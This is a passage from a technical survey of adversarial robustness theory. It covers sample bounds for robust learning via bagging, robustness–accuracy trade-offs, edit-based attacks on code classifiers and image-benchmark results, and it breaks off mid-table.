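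Proper learning also works if the sets of replacements aren't too large. If no input has more than N replacements, robust empirical risk minimisation needs on the order of d log N/ε examples in the realisable case, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A program with 20 library calls, each with three interchangeable forms, has about 3.5 billion versions, but log N is then only about 22. The bound fails if the adversary can insert unlimited unused statements, since N is then infinite.

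Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner, for any perturbation map. Their learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on many small subsets of the training data. A boosting algorithm then chooses among the resulting classifiers in rounds, giving more weight to replacements that earlier choices got wrong, until their majority vote is correct on every replacement of every training example. The vote needs only a few classifiers, so the final classifier can be reconstructed from a small part of the training data. Because it fits all the data but depends on only a few examples, it is unlikely to fit by luck.

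The sample size in that proof is of order d · d*/ε, again with logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, d*, exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input. For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as d, but it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so a class with d = 10 could have d* = 2,047. From 2019 until 2026, nobody knew whether robust learning needed so many more examples.

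### Voting among robust classifiers

It doesn't. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently, proved that in the realisable case

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples are enough for every perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved that (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough in the agnostic case, again up to a constant, where Montasser has extra logarithmic factors. No general bound can be much smaller, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can change nothing, and it already needs this many. If d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the realisable formula gives about 1,300 before multiplying by the constant. The old formula gives about two million for a class with d* = 2,047, even without its logarithmic factors.

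Both proofs use bagging, an old method that trains classifiers on random parts of the data and lets them vote. The version that Hanneke and Shaeiri call binomial bagging has four steps in the realisable case:

1. Toss a fair coin for each training example, and keep the example if the coin lands heads.
2. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on the examples kept.
3. Repeat this for every possible outcome of the tosses, which gives 2^m classifiers.
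4. Label each input by a majority vote of these classifiers.

Voting helps because the adversary must submit a single replacement. Each classifier may have a weak spot near almost every new input, as in the example with 3m inputs, but if the weak spots lie in different places, a replacement that fools one classifier doesn't fool the rest. Montasser expresses this by swapping the order of two operations, averaging over samples and choosing the worst replacement. If the adversary chooses a replacement after seeing one particular classifier, the average robust risk may never approach zero, however large the sample. If it must choose one replacement to use against all the classifiers that different samples would produce, the share it can fool shrinks roughly in proportion to d/m.

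Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their bound by leaving out one example at a time. They take m examples for which some classifier in H labels every replacement correctly. For each example, they run binomial bagging on the other m − 1 and test the vote on the one left out. The vote fails on q examples, and for each of these they pick a replacement zᵢ that it mislabels. They then count subsets in two ways to show that q is at most 60d.

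The first count shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. For each failed example, half of the 2^m subsets leave it out, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets mislabel zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that mislabels zᵢ. The classifiers mislabel at least q/4 of the q chosen replacements on average over all subsets. For the average to be this high, at least one subset in 16 must produce a classifier that mislabels q/5 or more of them.

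The second count shows that no single pattern of errors can be common. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least d. Some pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But a classifier trained on a subset that includes example i is right about all its replacements, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do so. Together these give

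$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q can't be too large. For d = 1, the inequality fails at q = 60, where the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

The argument uses the perturbation map only to choose one replacement for each failed example. The number of possible replacements doesn't matter, so the bound holds even for infinite reachable sets. A new example is statistically no different from one left out of the sample, so the vote's expected robust risk is at most 60d/m. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri take a further majority vote among classifiers trained on the first t examples, for many values of t. In the agnostic case, they also use held-out examples to set the share of votes an answer needs.

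The proof requires each voter to correctly classify every replacement of every example it trained on. Adversarial training often doesn't achieve this, because its attack misses some damaging replacements. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would help in practice, for example against robust overfitting, in which further training keeps improving results on attacked training examples but worsens them on new attacked examples.

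The required sample sizes can also be too large to be useful. A linear detector over the 22,761 library calls in the data that Wang and colleagues used has d = 22,762. They trained on 60% of 38,000 programs, or 22,800, so d/m is almost 1 and the bound doesn't rule out a classifier that is wrong about every program. Worst-case bounds for ordinary learning have the same weakness.

### What "no additional cost" leaves out

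Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness "incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost", where cost means the number of examples. They compare the learner with the best robust risk in H, which may itself be high, and their result does not limit how much standard accuracy the learner loses.

In the earlier example, 200 programs each use either call A or call B, and half of them are malicious. Suppose H contains the four possible rules based on that choice: flag A, flag B, flag everything or flag nothing. Flagging A has a standard accuracy of 80%, but if an adversary can swap the calls in any program, this rule is wrong about some version of every program, so its robust accuracy is zero. Flagging everything or nothing gives the best robust accuracy in H, which is 50%. With enough examples, a learner that meets the guarantee will therefore get within ε of 50% robust accuracy,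 and its standard accuracy will also be 50%. Robustness thus lowers standard accuracy by 30 percentage points, and more examples can't recover them.

The other qualification is that the bounds are distribution-free. They cover the least favourable D, and for a particular D, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes whose inputs form round, bell-shaped clouds in n dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs at least on the order of √n/log n (about 11 for n = 10,000), whatever the training algorithm or type of model. This is compatible with the 2026 results, because the worst-case number for linear classifiers is of order n for both kinds of learning, and the clouds require fewer examples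 than that for either kind.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap in experiments with images. They trained networks on random subsets of the training images and, for each subset size, kept the best result over a range of settings. The networks needed significantly more training images to reach any given accuracy on attacked test images than to reach the same accuracy on unaltered ones.

Some of the additional examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into two parts, one for whether the classifier's answers are stable under perturbation and one for whether they are correct. Checking stability doesn't require labels. They prove that, in the setting Schmidt and colleagues studied, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning with enough unlabelled data. An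 adversarial training method based on this idea also improved robustness on two standard image datasets.

More training data can, though, widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers' errors on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for two simple statistical models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, and worked out when the gap begins to narrow.

For some adversaries, robust learning needs fewer examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which the adversary can turn any input into any other, and H contains every possible classifier over infinitely many inputs. H has infinite VC dimension, so ordinary learning is impossible. But only the two constant classifiers can have a robust risk below 1, and if one of them is always right, a single example is enough to identify it. So although a finite VC dimension is sufficient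 for robust learning, it isn't necessary.

### Learning when edits keep the correct label

If edits never change the correct label, a learner can use them to learn more from each example. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, analyse this for edits that form a mathematical group, and call an input's equivalence group its orbit. They measure success by standard accuracy, so their learner uses the edits as information about the task and doesn't face an adversary.

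The usual way to use such knowledge is data augmentation, which adds every edited version of each training example to the training set. Shao and colleagues show that its benefit depends on how many orbits the classifiers in H can label freely. Suppose H can label k images, each in n rotations, in every possible way. Then H has VC dimension nk, but there are only k orbits, each made up of one image and its rotations. The number of examples augmentation needs grows with k, because the label of one image determines the labels of all its rotations.

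Augmentation is still not always the best method. It uses the edited versions of the training examples but ignores those of the input being classified. A better learner checks which labels H could give to the whole orbit of the new input. In one construction by Shao and colleagues, H contains a classifier that correctly classifies every version of every natural input, yet every proper learner, with or without augmentation, needs on the order of d/ε examples. The better learner needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with d.

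Augmentation can do harm when no classifier in H is right about both the original examples and their edited versions. Shao and colleagues describe photographs in which land birds always appear against land and water birds against water. The edits replace one background with the other. H contains two rules, both based only on the background. One labels birds against water as water birds and birds against land as land birds, and the other does the reverse. Ordinary training finds the right rule from one photograph. After augmentation, every bird appears against both backgrounds, and each rule is wrong about half of the images. A learner that can't tell which photographs are originals must therefore learn the birds more or less one by one. The background has the same role here as the choice between calls A and B. The best learners in this setting keep track of which examples are original.

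### Learning without a list of edits

All these methods use a known set of edits. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* instead gives the learner an attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns an edited version of the example that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. The learner doesn't need to know how the oracle works.

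A class is robustly learnable with such an oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite; a finite VC dimension is no longer enough. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can't avoid if examples arrive one at a time in the least helpful order. For example, the rules that output "yes" above some threshold between 0 and 1 have VC dimension 1, but an opponent can force any number of mistakes by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold may still lie and declaring every answer wrong. If the threshold instead applies to a count of up to 22,761 library calls, the opponent can force only 14 mistakes, because each one halves the range.

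One of the learning algorithms goes through the training examples repeatedly and uses the oracle to attack the current classifier on each. It treats every successful attack as a new example and updates the classifier. In the realisable case, the number of successful attacks can't exceed the Littlestone dimension, so eventually no attack on the training examples succeeds.

When the learner trains against a real attack tool, which may miss damaging replacements, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same tool, and only if the tool doesn't adapt. A developer who trains a malware detector against one published attack therefore has no guarantee against a different one. The same work also studies a learner that watches a live attacker and updates after every successful attack. This learner limits the total number of successful attacks, but the best known upper and lower bounds on that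 number may be exponentially far apart.

### The cost of computation

Robust empirical risk minimisation requires finding the worst replacement for each training example, and for program edits this search can be extremely hard. Wang and colleagues prove that finding a replacement with the highest loss is PSPACE-hard when inputs have n bits and the adversary can chain any number of edits. Their proof uses a loss that is 1 exactly when the input has some chosen property, so the adversary has to determine whether any chain of edits leads to an input with that property. This is the reachability problem from software verification, where engineers check whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. Reaching such an input may take as many as 2ⁿ − 1 edits, even though storing the current input takes only n bits.

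Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same problem about finite automata to study an adversary who can make only a limited number of edits. Earlier work had shown that finding a norm-bounded attack on a neural network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest that finding an attack that edits a program belongs to a higher complexity class.

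These are worst cases, and some searches are easy despite an enormous number of candidates. For example, a program with n calls and k forms of each has kⁿ variants, but if a detector adds up a weight for each call, the adversary can choose the best form of each call separately. For 20 calls with three forms each, this takes only 60 comparisons. This shortcut fails for a neural network, where the effect of one call depends on the others. Normalising shrinks the search by removing these variants before training.

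The search made training much slower in the authorship experiments by Wang and colleagues. Ordinary training took less than 12 hours on a server with 72 processor cores, and normalising added less than 12 more. Adversarial training took more than 20 days, even after the researchers had weakened the attack to save time.

Finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard even in simple classes. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) considers classifiers that label an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Linear programming can find one that fits all the training examples, but when an adversary can alter the inputs, it is NP-hard to tell whether some classifier in the class has zero robust error or all of them have robust error above a certain level.

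Bagging multiplies this computation. Exact binomial bagging runs robust empirical risk minimisation 2^m times for m examples, which is a 302-digit number when m is 1,000. Both 2026 papers show that a random selection of subsets is enough, which reduces the number of runs to the order of d* plus a logarithmic term. These runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas the 2019 boosting method had to work in sequence.

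Montasser also proves that some classes need this many runs. For every d, he constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any learner limited to d* − 1 runs can have a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. With fewer than d* classifiers, there is always a pair of inputs with opposite correct labels where each classifier gives both inputs the same label, so the learner can't tell which is which. In ordinary learning, three runs and a majority vote are enough.

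For d = 10, the class needs at least 2,047 runs. If each run took 20 days, as adversarial training did for authorship attribution, running them one after another would take 112 years, and running them in parallel on 2,047 servers would take 20 days. Many common classes need fewer runs. The number needed grows only in proportion to d for linear classifiers, and at most as a power of d for feed-forward networks of simple threshold units.

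## Robustness against accuracy under small numerical perturbations

Even with unlimited examples and computing power, the most robust classifier may be less accurate on unaltered inputs than an ordinary one. Researchers have argued about the reason since 2018, mostly for norm-bounded perturbations of images. The data distribution may rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, in which case more data and better algorithms can't help. Or such a classifier may exist but training doesn't find it, because there are too few examples, the class of classifiers is too simple, or the learning algorithm selects a worse one. In that case, the accuracy loss can shrink as methods improve.

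### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the data can force a trade-off. Its example is an artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

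With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of any one weak feature is right only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Training for standard accuracy will therefore produce a classifier that relies on the weak features.

If an adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, it can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the sign of their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

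This attack limits every classifier, whatever its form. Suppose f has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ.

1. On unaltered inputs, the weak features come from the correct class, so f is wrong exactly when it goes against them.
2. The first feature conflicts with the weak ones on a share 1 − p of unaltered inputs. Let b be the fraction of these conflicting inputs on which f goes against the weak features, and let a be the same fraction for inputs without a conflict. Then pa + (1 − p)b ≤ δ.
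3. After the attack, the weak features come from the wrong class, so f is right only when it goes against them. Conflicts now occur on a share p of inputs. Attacked inputs with a conflict look just like unaltered inputs with a conflict, so a and b stay the same, and f's robust accuracy is at most pb + (1 − p)a.
4. Since p is at least ½, each term in this sum is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in step 2.

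Together these give

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 1%) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At δ = 5%, the bound is 95%. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches this bound, with standard and robust accuracy both at 95%.

The derivation doesn't involve a training set, so more data can't remove the conflict. The training method still has a large effect on robust accuracy. For a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a common kind of linear classifier gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives p for both.

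They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly related to the label, but adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only the more informative pixels. As they added weaker pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

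The premise most open to dispute is that an altered input keeps its original label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider only "consistent" perturbations, which leave the probability of each label unchanged. The shift of 2η isn't consistent, because someone who knew the distribution exactly and saw only the altered input would usually choose the other label. Raghunathan and colleagues argue, however, that at least one classifier is both accurate and robust to imperceptible changes to photographs, because a person labels the original and altered versions correctly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

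### Perturbations that cross from one class to another

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The first part, R_nat, is the standard error. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the probability that f labels an input correctly but assigns a different label to some point within ε of it. The equation holds for every classifier, since an adversary succeeds either because f was already wrong or because a small change makes it wrong. The equation alone doesn't imply that reducing one part increases the other.

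Their example of a conflict between robustness and accuracy uses a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval consists of stripes of width ε with alternating labels, so ε = 0.1 gives ten stripes. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest standard accuracy possible for the distribution, labels every stripe correctly and has a standard error of 0. But every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A constant classifier never changes its answer, so its boundary error is 0, but it mislabels half the inputs, so its standard and robust errors are both ½.

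No classifier can have a robust error below ½ here. Each x can be paired with x + ε, which lies in the next stripe and has the opposite label. An adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, and whichever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two originals.

In this example, however, the correct label changes when the adversary pushes x into the next stripe. Diochnos and colleagues recommend defining an error as disagreement with the correct label of the altered input. Under that definition, the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors. The example is relevant to images only if pictures of different things can be as close together as the stripes.

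Zhang and colleagues also turned their equation into a training method, TRADES. It adds to the usual loss a penalty that grows with the largest difference between the classifier's output on x and its output on any altered version of x. The developer chooses the penalty's weight. In the striped example, a very heavy penalty leads to the constant classifier and a very light one to the Bayes-optimal classifier.

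### Are the classes far enough apart?

Accuracy and robustness need not conflict if inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, because an adversary limited to ε can move an input at most halfway to one with a different label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that an accurate and robust classifier then exists. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member.

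Suppose x belongs to class y and an adversary moves it to z, at most ε away. The distance from z to class y is at most ε, because x is in that class. Every member of another class is at least 2ε from x, and therefore at least ε from z. So, except for possible ties at exactly ε, y is still the nearest class and the classifier labels every altered input correctly.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image collections, including CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), SVHN (house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of the categories in the much larger ImageNet). They used the maximum norm on a scale from 0 to 1.

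| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

All these distances exceed 2ε. For SVHN, Yang and colleagues first set aside three of the 73,257 training images (two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture). In Restricted ImageNet, they found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' condition, because a bell curve extends without limit, so inputs from the two classes can in principle be arbitrarily close.

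The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover finite collections, while the theorem covers every input the distribution can produce. Samples from the artificial task would pass the same test easily. With 10,000 weak features, noise alone makes nearly every pair of inputs with different labels differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, even among tens of thousands of samples, and the test requires a distance of only 2ε = 0.12. Yet a classifier with 99% standard accuracy on that task can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

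Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue, correctly, that close pairs with different labels must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But in the artificial task, accuracy and robustness conflict even though the sample contains no close pairs. A classifier that is accurate and robust on a given test set may exist even if it can't be learned from other examples.

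Distance between the images in a collection also doesn't guarantee that altered images keep their meaning. The theorem would allow an ε of up to about 0.37 for MNIST. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, people agreed on a new digit for about a fifth of them. The nearest-class classifier would keep the old label for all of these images, which would count as a success under the theorem.

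Some images don't have a single correct label. According to Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, people who relabelled CIFAR-10 were uncertain about more than a third of the images. If 70% of people call a blurred animal a dog and 30% call it a cat, even the best classifier disagrees with 30% of them. This uncertainty limits standard accuracy, and requiring the same answer for all neighbouring images can lower the limit further. Zhang and Sun prove that the limit rises if the classifier may change its answer on a small share of the neighbours. That is a reasonable standard for random noise, but an adversary would look for the neighbours where the answer changes.

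The training results of Yang and colleagues better support blaming the methods. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, TRADES training raised their larger network's accuracy under attack from 86% to 99% without lowering its standard accuracy, which was 99.5% after ordinary training and 99.6% after TRADES. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images, so much of its robustness didn't carry over to new images.

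They tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The best ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 96.7%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the most robust network trained with it had a standard accuracy of only 84.7%. The attack in these tests took only ten steps, so a stronger one might lower the accuracy under attack.

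### How correct extra examples can raise the standard error

A training method can lose accuracy even when every altered example is correctly labeled and a perfect classifier exists. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where the learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features. The data has no noise, but it has fewer examples than features, so many sets of weights fit it. The learner chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

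In a small version of their example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the learner sees one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with the value 1. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit it, which are (0, 0, 1). An adversary may add (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to any input. This never changes the true value, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = 0. The altered training input is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), and its true value is still 1, but the learned weights predict 0.9.

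Robust training adds the altered example to the data. The weights fit both the original and altered examples only if the third weight is 1 and the first two add up to 1. The smallest such weights are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which wrongly put weight on the second feature.

The effect on new inputs depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the first two features are uncorrelated and their squares average 1 and 10. The original weights are wrong only about the first feature, so their average squared error is 1² × 1 = 1. The new weights are off by 0.5 on both features, so their error is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75. The standard error has nearly tripled, although the extra example was correct and ruled out only wrong answers. It rose because the learner, which is designed to keep weights small, split the missing weight equally between two features that affect the error very unequally. If all features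 varied equally and independently, extra examples could never raise the error in this way.

Unlabelled inputs can help recover the lost accuracy, because they show how much each feature varies. In robust self-training, a method from earlier work, an ordinary classifier first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second classifier then learns to match those labels while keeping its predictions stable under the adversary's changes. In the example, the second learner must again give the first two features weights that add up to 1. Of the weights that meet this condition, it picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary learner's. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and their error is only about 0.09.

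Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary learner, and its robust error equals its standard error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
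| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the unlabelled images to adversarial training improved both kinds of accuracy, so some of the 7.9 points that adversarial training alone had lost were not an unavoidable result of the data. An ordinary classifier given the same images was still 4.6 points more accurate than the better of the two robust ones. This gap doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover neural networks.

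Training against rotations and shifts of the image raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. A rotated frog is still clearly a frog, so learning to classify rotated frogs also helps a classifier with unaltered ones.

If limited data cause the loss in standard accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, as Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and began to hurt it as they became plentiful. Both findings can be right for different amounts of data, because Chen and colleagues showed that the loss can grow before it shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who proved that for certain models the loss eventually disappears if the adversary is weak, but remains even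 with unlimited data if the adversary is strong enough to change the true label.

### One radius for every input

All the classifiers discussed so far had to withstand perturbations of up to the same size ε around every input, even where the classes are very close together. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue that this requirement causes part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

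Let h_B be the Bayes-optimal classifier, and let Φ(r) be the probability that an input has a point within r to which h_B gives a different label. Let h_r be the classifier with the lowest robust error for radius r. Writing L for the standard error and L_r for the robust error,

$$L(h_r)\;\le\;L_r(h_r)\;\le\;L_r(h_B)\;\le\;L(h_B)+\Phi(r).$$

The first inequality holds because a robust error is never lower than the standard one, and the second because h_r has the lowest robust error. The last step holds because an adversary can defeat h_B only where h_B is already wrong or where its prediction changes within distance r. If Φ(r) is 2%, the standard accuracy of h_r is therefore at most two percentage points below that of h_B. When r is only slightly too large, however, Chowdhury and Urner show that h_r and h_B can disagree on half of all inputs, even for distributions with clearly separated classes.

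A single perturbation radius r can be too large for some points and too small for others, as an example with four equally likely points in a plane shows. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and are only 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) also have different labels but are 1.1 apart. With r = 0.1, a classifier can be correct and robust at all four points. With r = 0.5, it can't be correct and robust at either point on the left without mislabelling the other, so the most robust classifier has a standard accuracy of 75%. But r = 0.1 requires very little robustness on the right, where a radius of 0.5 would be easy to achieve.

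Their alternative lets the radius vary. Let B^h(x) be the largest ball around x on which a classifier h gives a single label. The adaptive robust loss is

$$\ell^{ar}(h,x,y)=\mathbb 1\big[\,h(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ B^{h_B}(x)\not\subseteq B^{h}(x)\,\big].$$

Under adaptive loss, a classifier h makes an error at x if its label is wrong, or if its label changes closer to x than that of the Bayes-optimal classifier h_B does. Between the regions where data occur, h_B assigns the label of the nearer region. The adaptive loss of h_B equals its standard error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict by this measure.

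Nobody knows h_B for real data, so they also give a version that a developer can compute. For each training example, the developer finds the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The classifier must then give the same answer everywhere in a ball around the example, whose radius is a fraction c of that distance. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap. With c = ½, the points on the left get a radius of 0.1 and those on the right 0.55. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls still approaches perfect standard accuracy, provided each input has a definite label. The number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is useless for photographs.

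Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. They prove that no classifier as accurate as the Bayes-optimal one can have larger robust regions everywhere than a classifier that extends the Bayes-optimal labels in this way. Nearest-neighbor classifiers approach this classifier as the training data increase, if the number of neighbors that vote grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples.

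Adapting the radius doesn't restrict a real adversary, who can still change any input by ε. In the task with one reliable feature, the Bayes-optimal classifier has an adaptive loss below 1%, yet an adversary can reverse almost all of its answers with changes of 0.06. The adaptive loss doesn't count those reversals as errors, because the evidence in the altered input favours the other label. A security engineer who needs the original label would still count them as failures.

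### Theory from October 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, ask how far the best robust classifier can be from the Bayes-optimal one if the learner may choose any classifier. They compare the regions that the two classifiers assign to a given label, measuring how far a point in one region can be from the nearest point in the other. This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

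An earlier bound was of order ε^(1/(n+2)) for n features. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, that expression is about 0.96, while √ε is 0.1. The constants in the new bound still depend on the distribution and typically grow with the number of features. The theorem also requires one label to become clearly more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

This "geometric accuracy" differs from standard accuracy, which is the share of correct answers. Near the boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so moving it slightly usually lowers standard accuracy only a little. The number of examples needed for a finite-data version grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for the nearest-neighbour guarantee.

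Morris and colleagues contrast their result with work on simple classifiers. Nakkiran had found a task in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust, and suggested that robustness needs more complex classifiers. Morris and colleagues also describe Tsipras and colleagues' bound as a bound for linear classifiers, but its derivation covers every classifier. That bound doesn't contradict the new theorem, because the first feature in Tsipras and colleagues' task takes only two values, which the theorem doesn't allow. The theorem is also most informative when ε is small compared with the differences between the classes, and in that task ε is large enough to reverse the evidence of the weak features.

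A second result shows the distribution itself forcing a loss in a less contrived setting. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The models are simplified transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each task has two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds with opposite means. If the features are independent, and feature i has mean μᵢ (up to the sign of the label) and variance λᵢ, the best robust classifier gives it the weight

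$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

The number τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the size of the allowed change. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The most accurate classifier has weights 1 and 10, so it relies heavily on the second feature, which has a small mean but varies very little. An adversary who can move the input by about 0.51 makes τ equal to 1, and the best robust weights are then 0.5 and 0.1.

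| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 92% | 1% |
| Most robust | 85% | 69% |

Both rows assume perfect knowledge of the distribution, so the loss of seven points comes entirely from the distribution itself. Kumano proves that the loss can persist even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in the prompt. The main result is that a deep enough model, adversarially trained on many tasks, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks in the same family, even though its prompt contains only unaltered examples. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this, even with unlimited data, unless all the useful features have the same variance.

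Kumano also tested more realistic transformers on pairs of image categories they hadn't seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

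### How much accuracy robust image models lose

Papers on robust models usually report standard and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison in July 2026 for 184 of 186 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue of robust image classifiers tested with a standard set of four attacks. He compared each model with the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The table gives the mean loss of standard accuracy in percentage points, with the number of matched models in brackets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

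| Images and allowed change | Models | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
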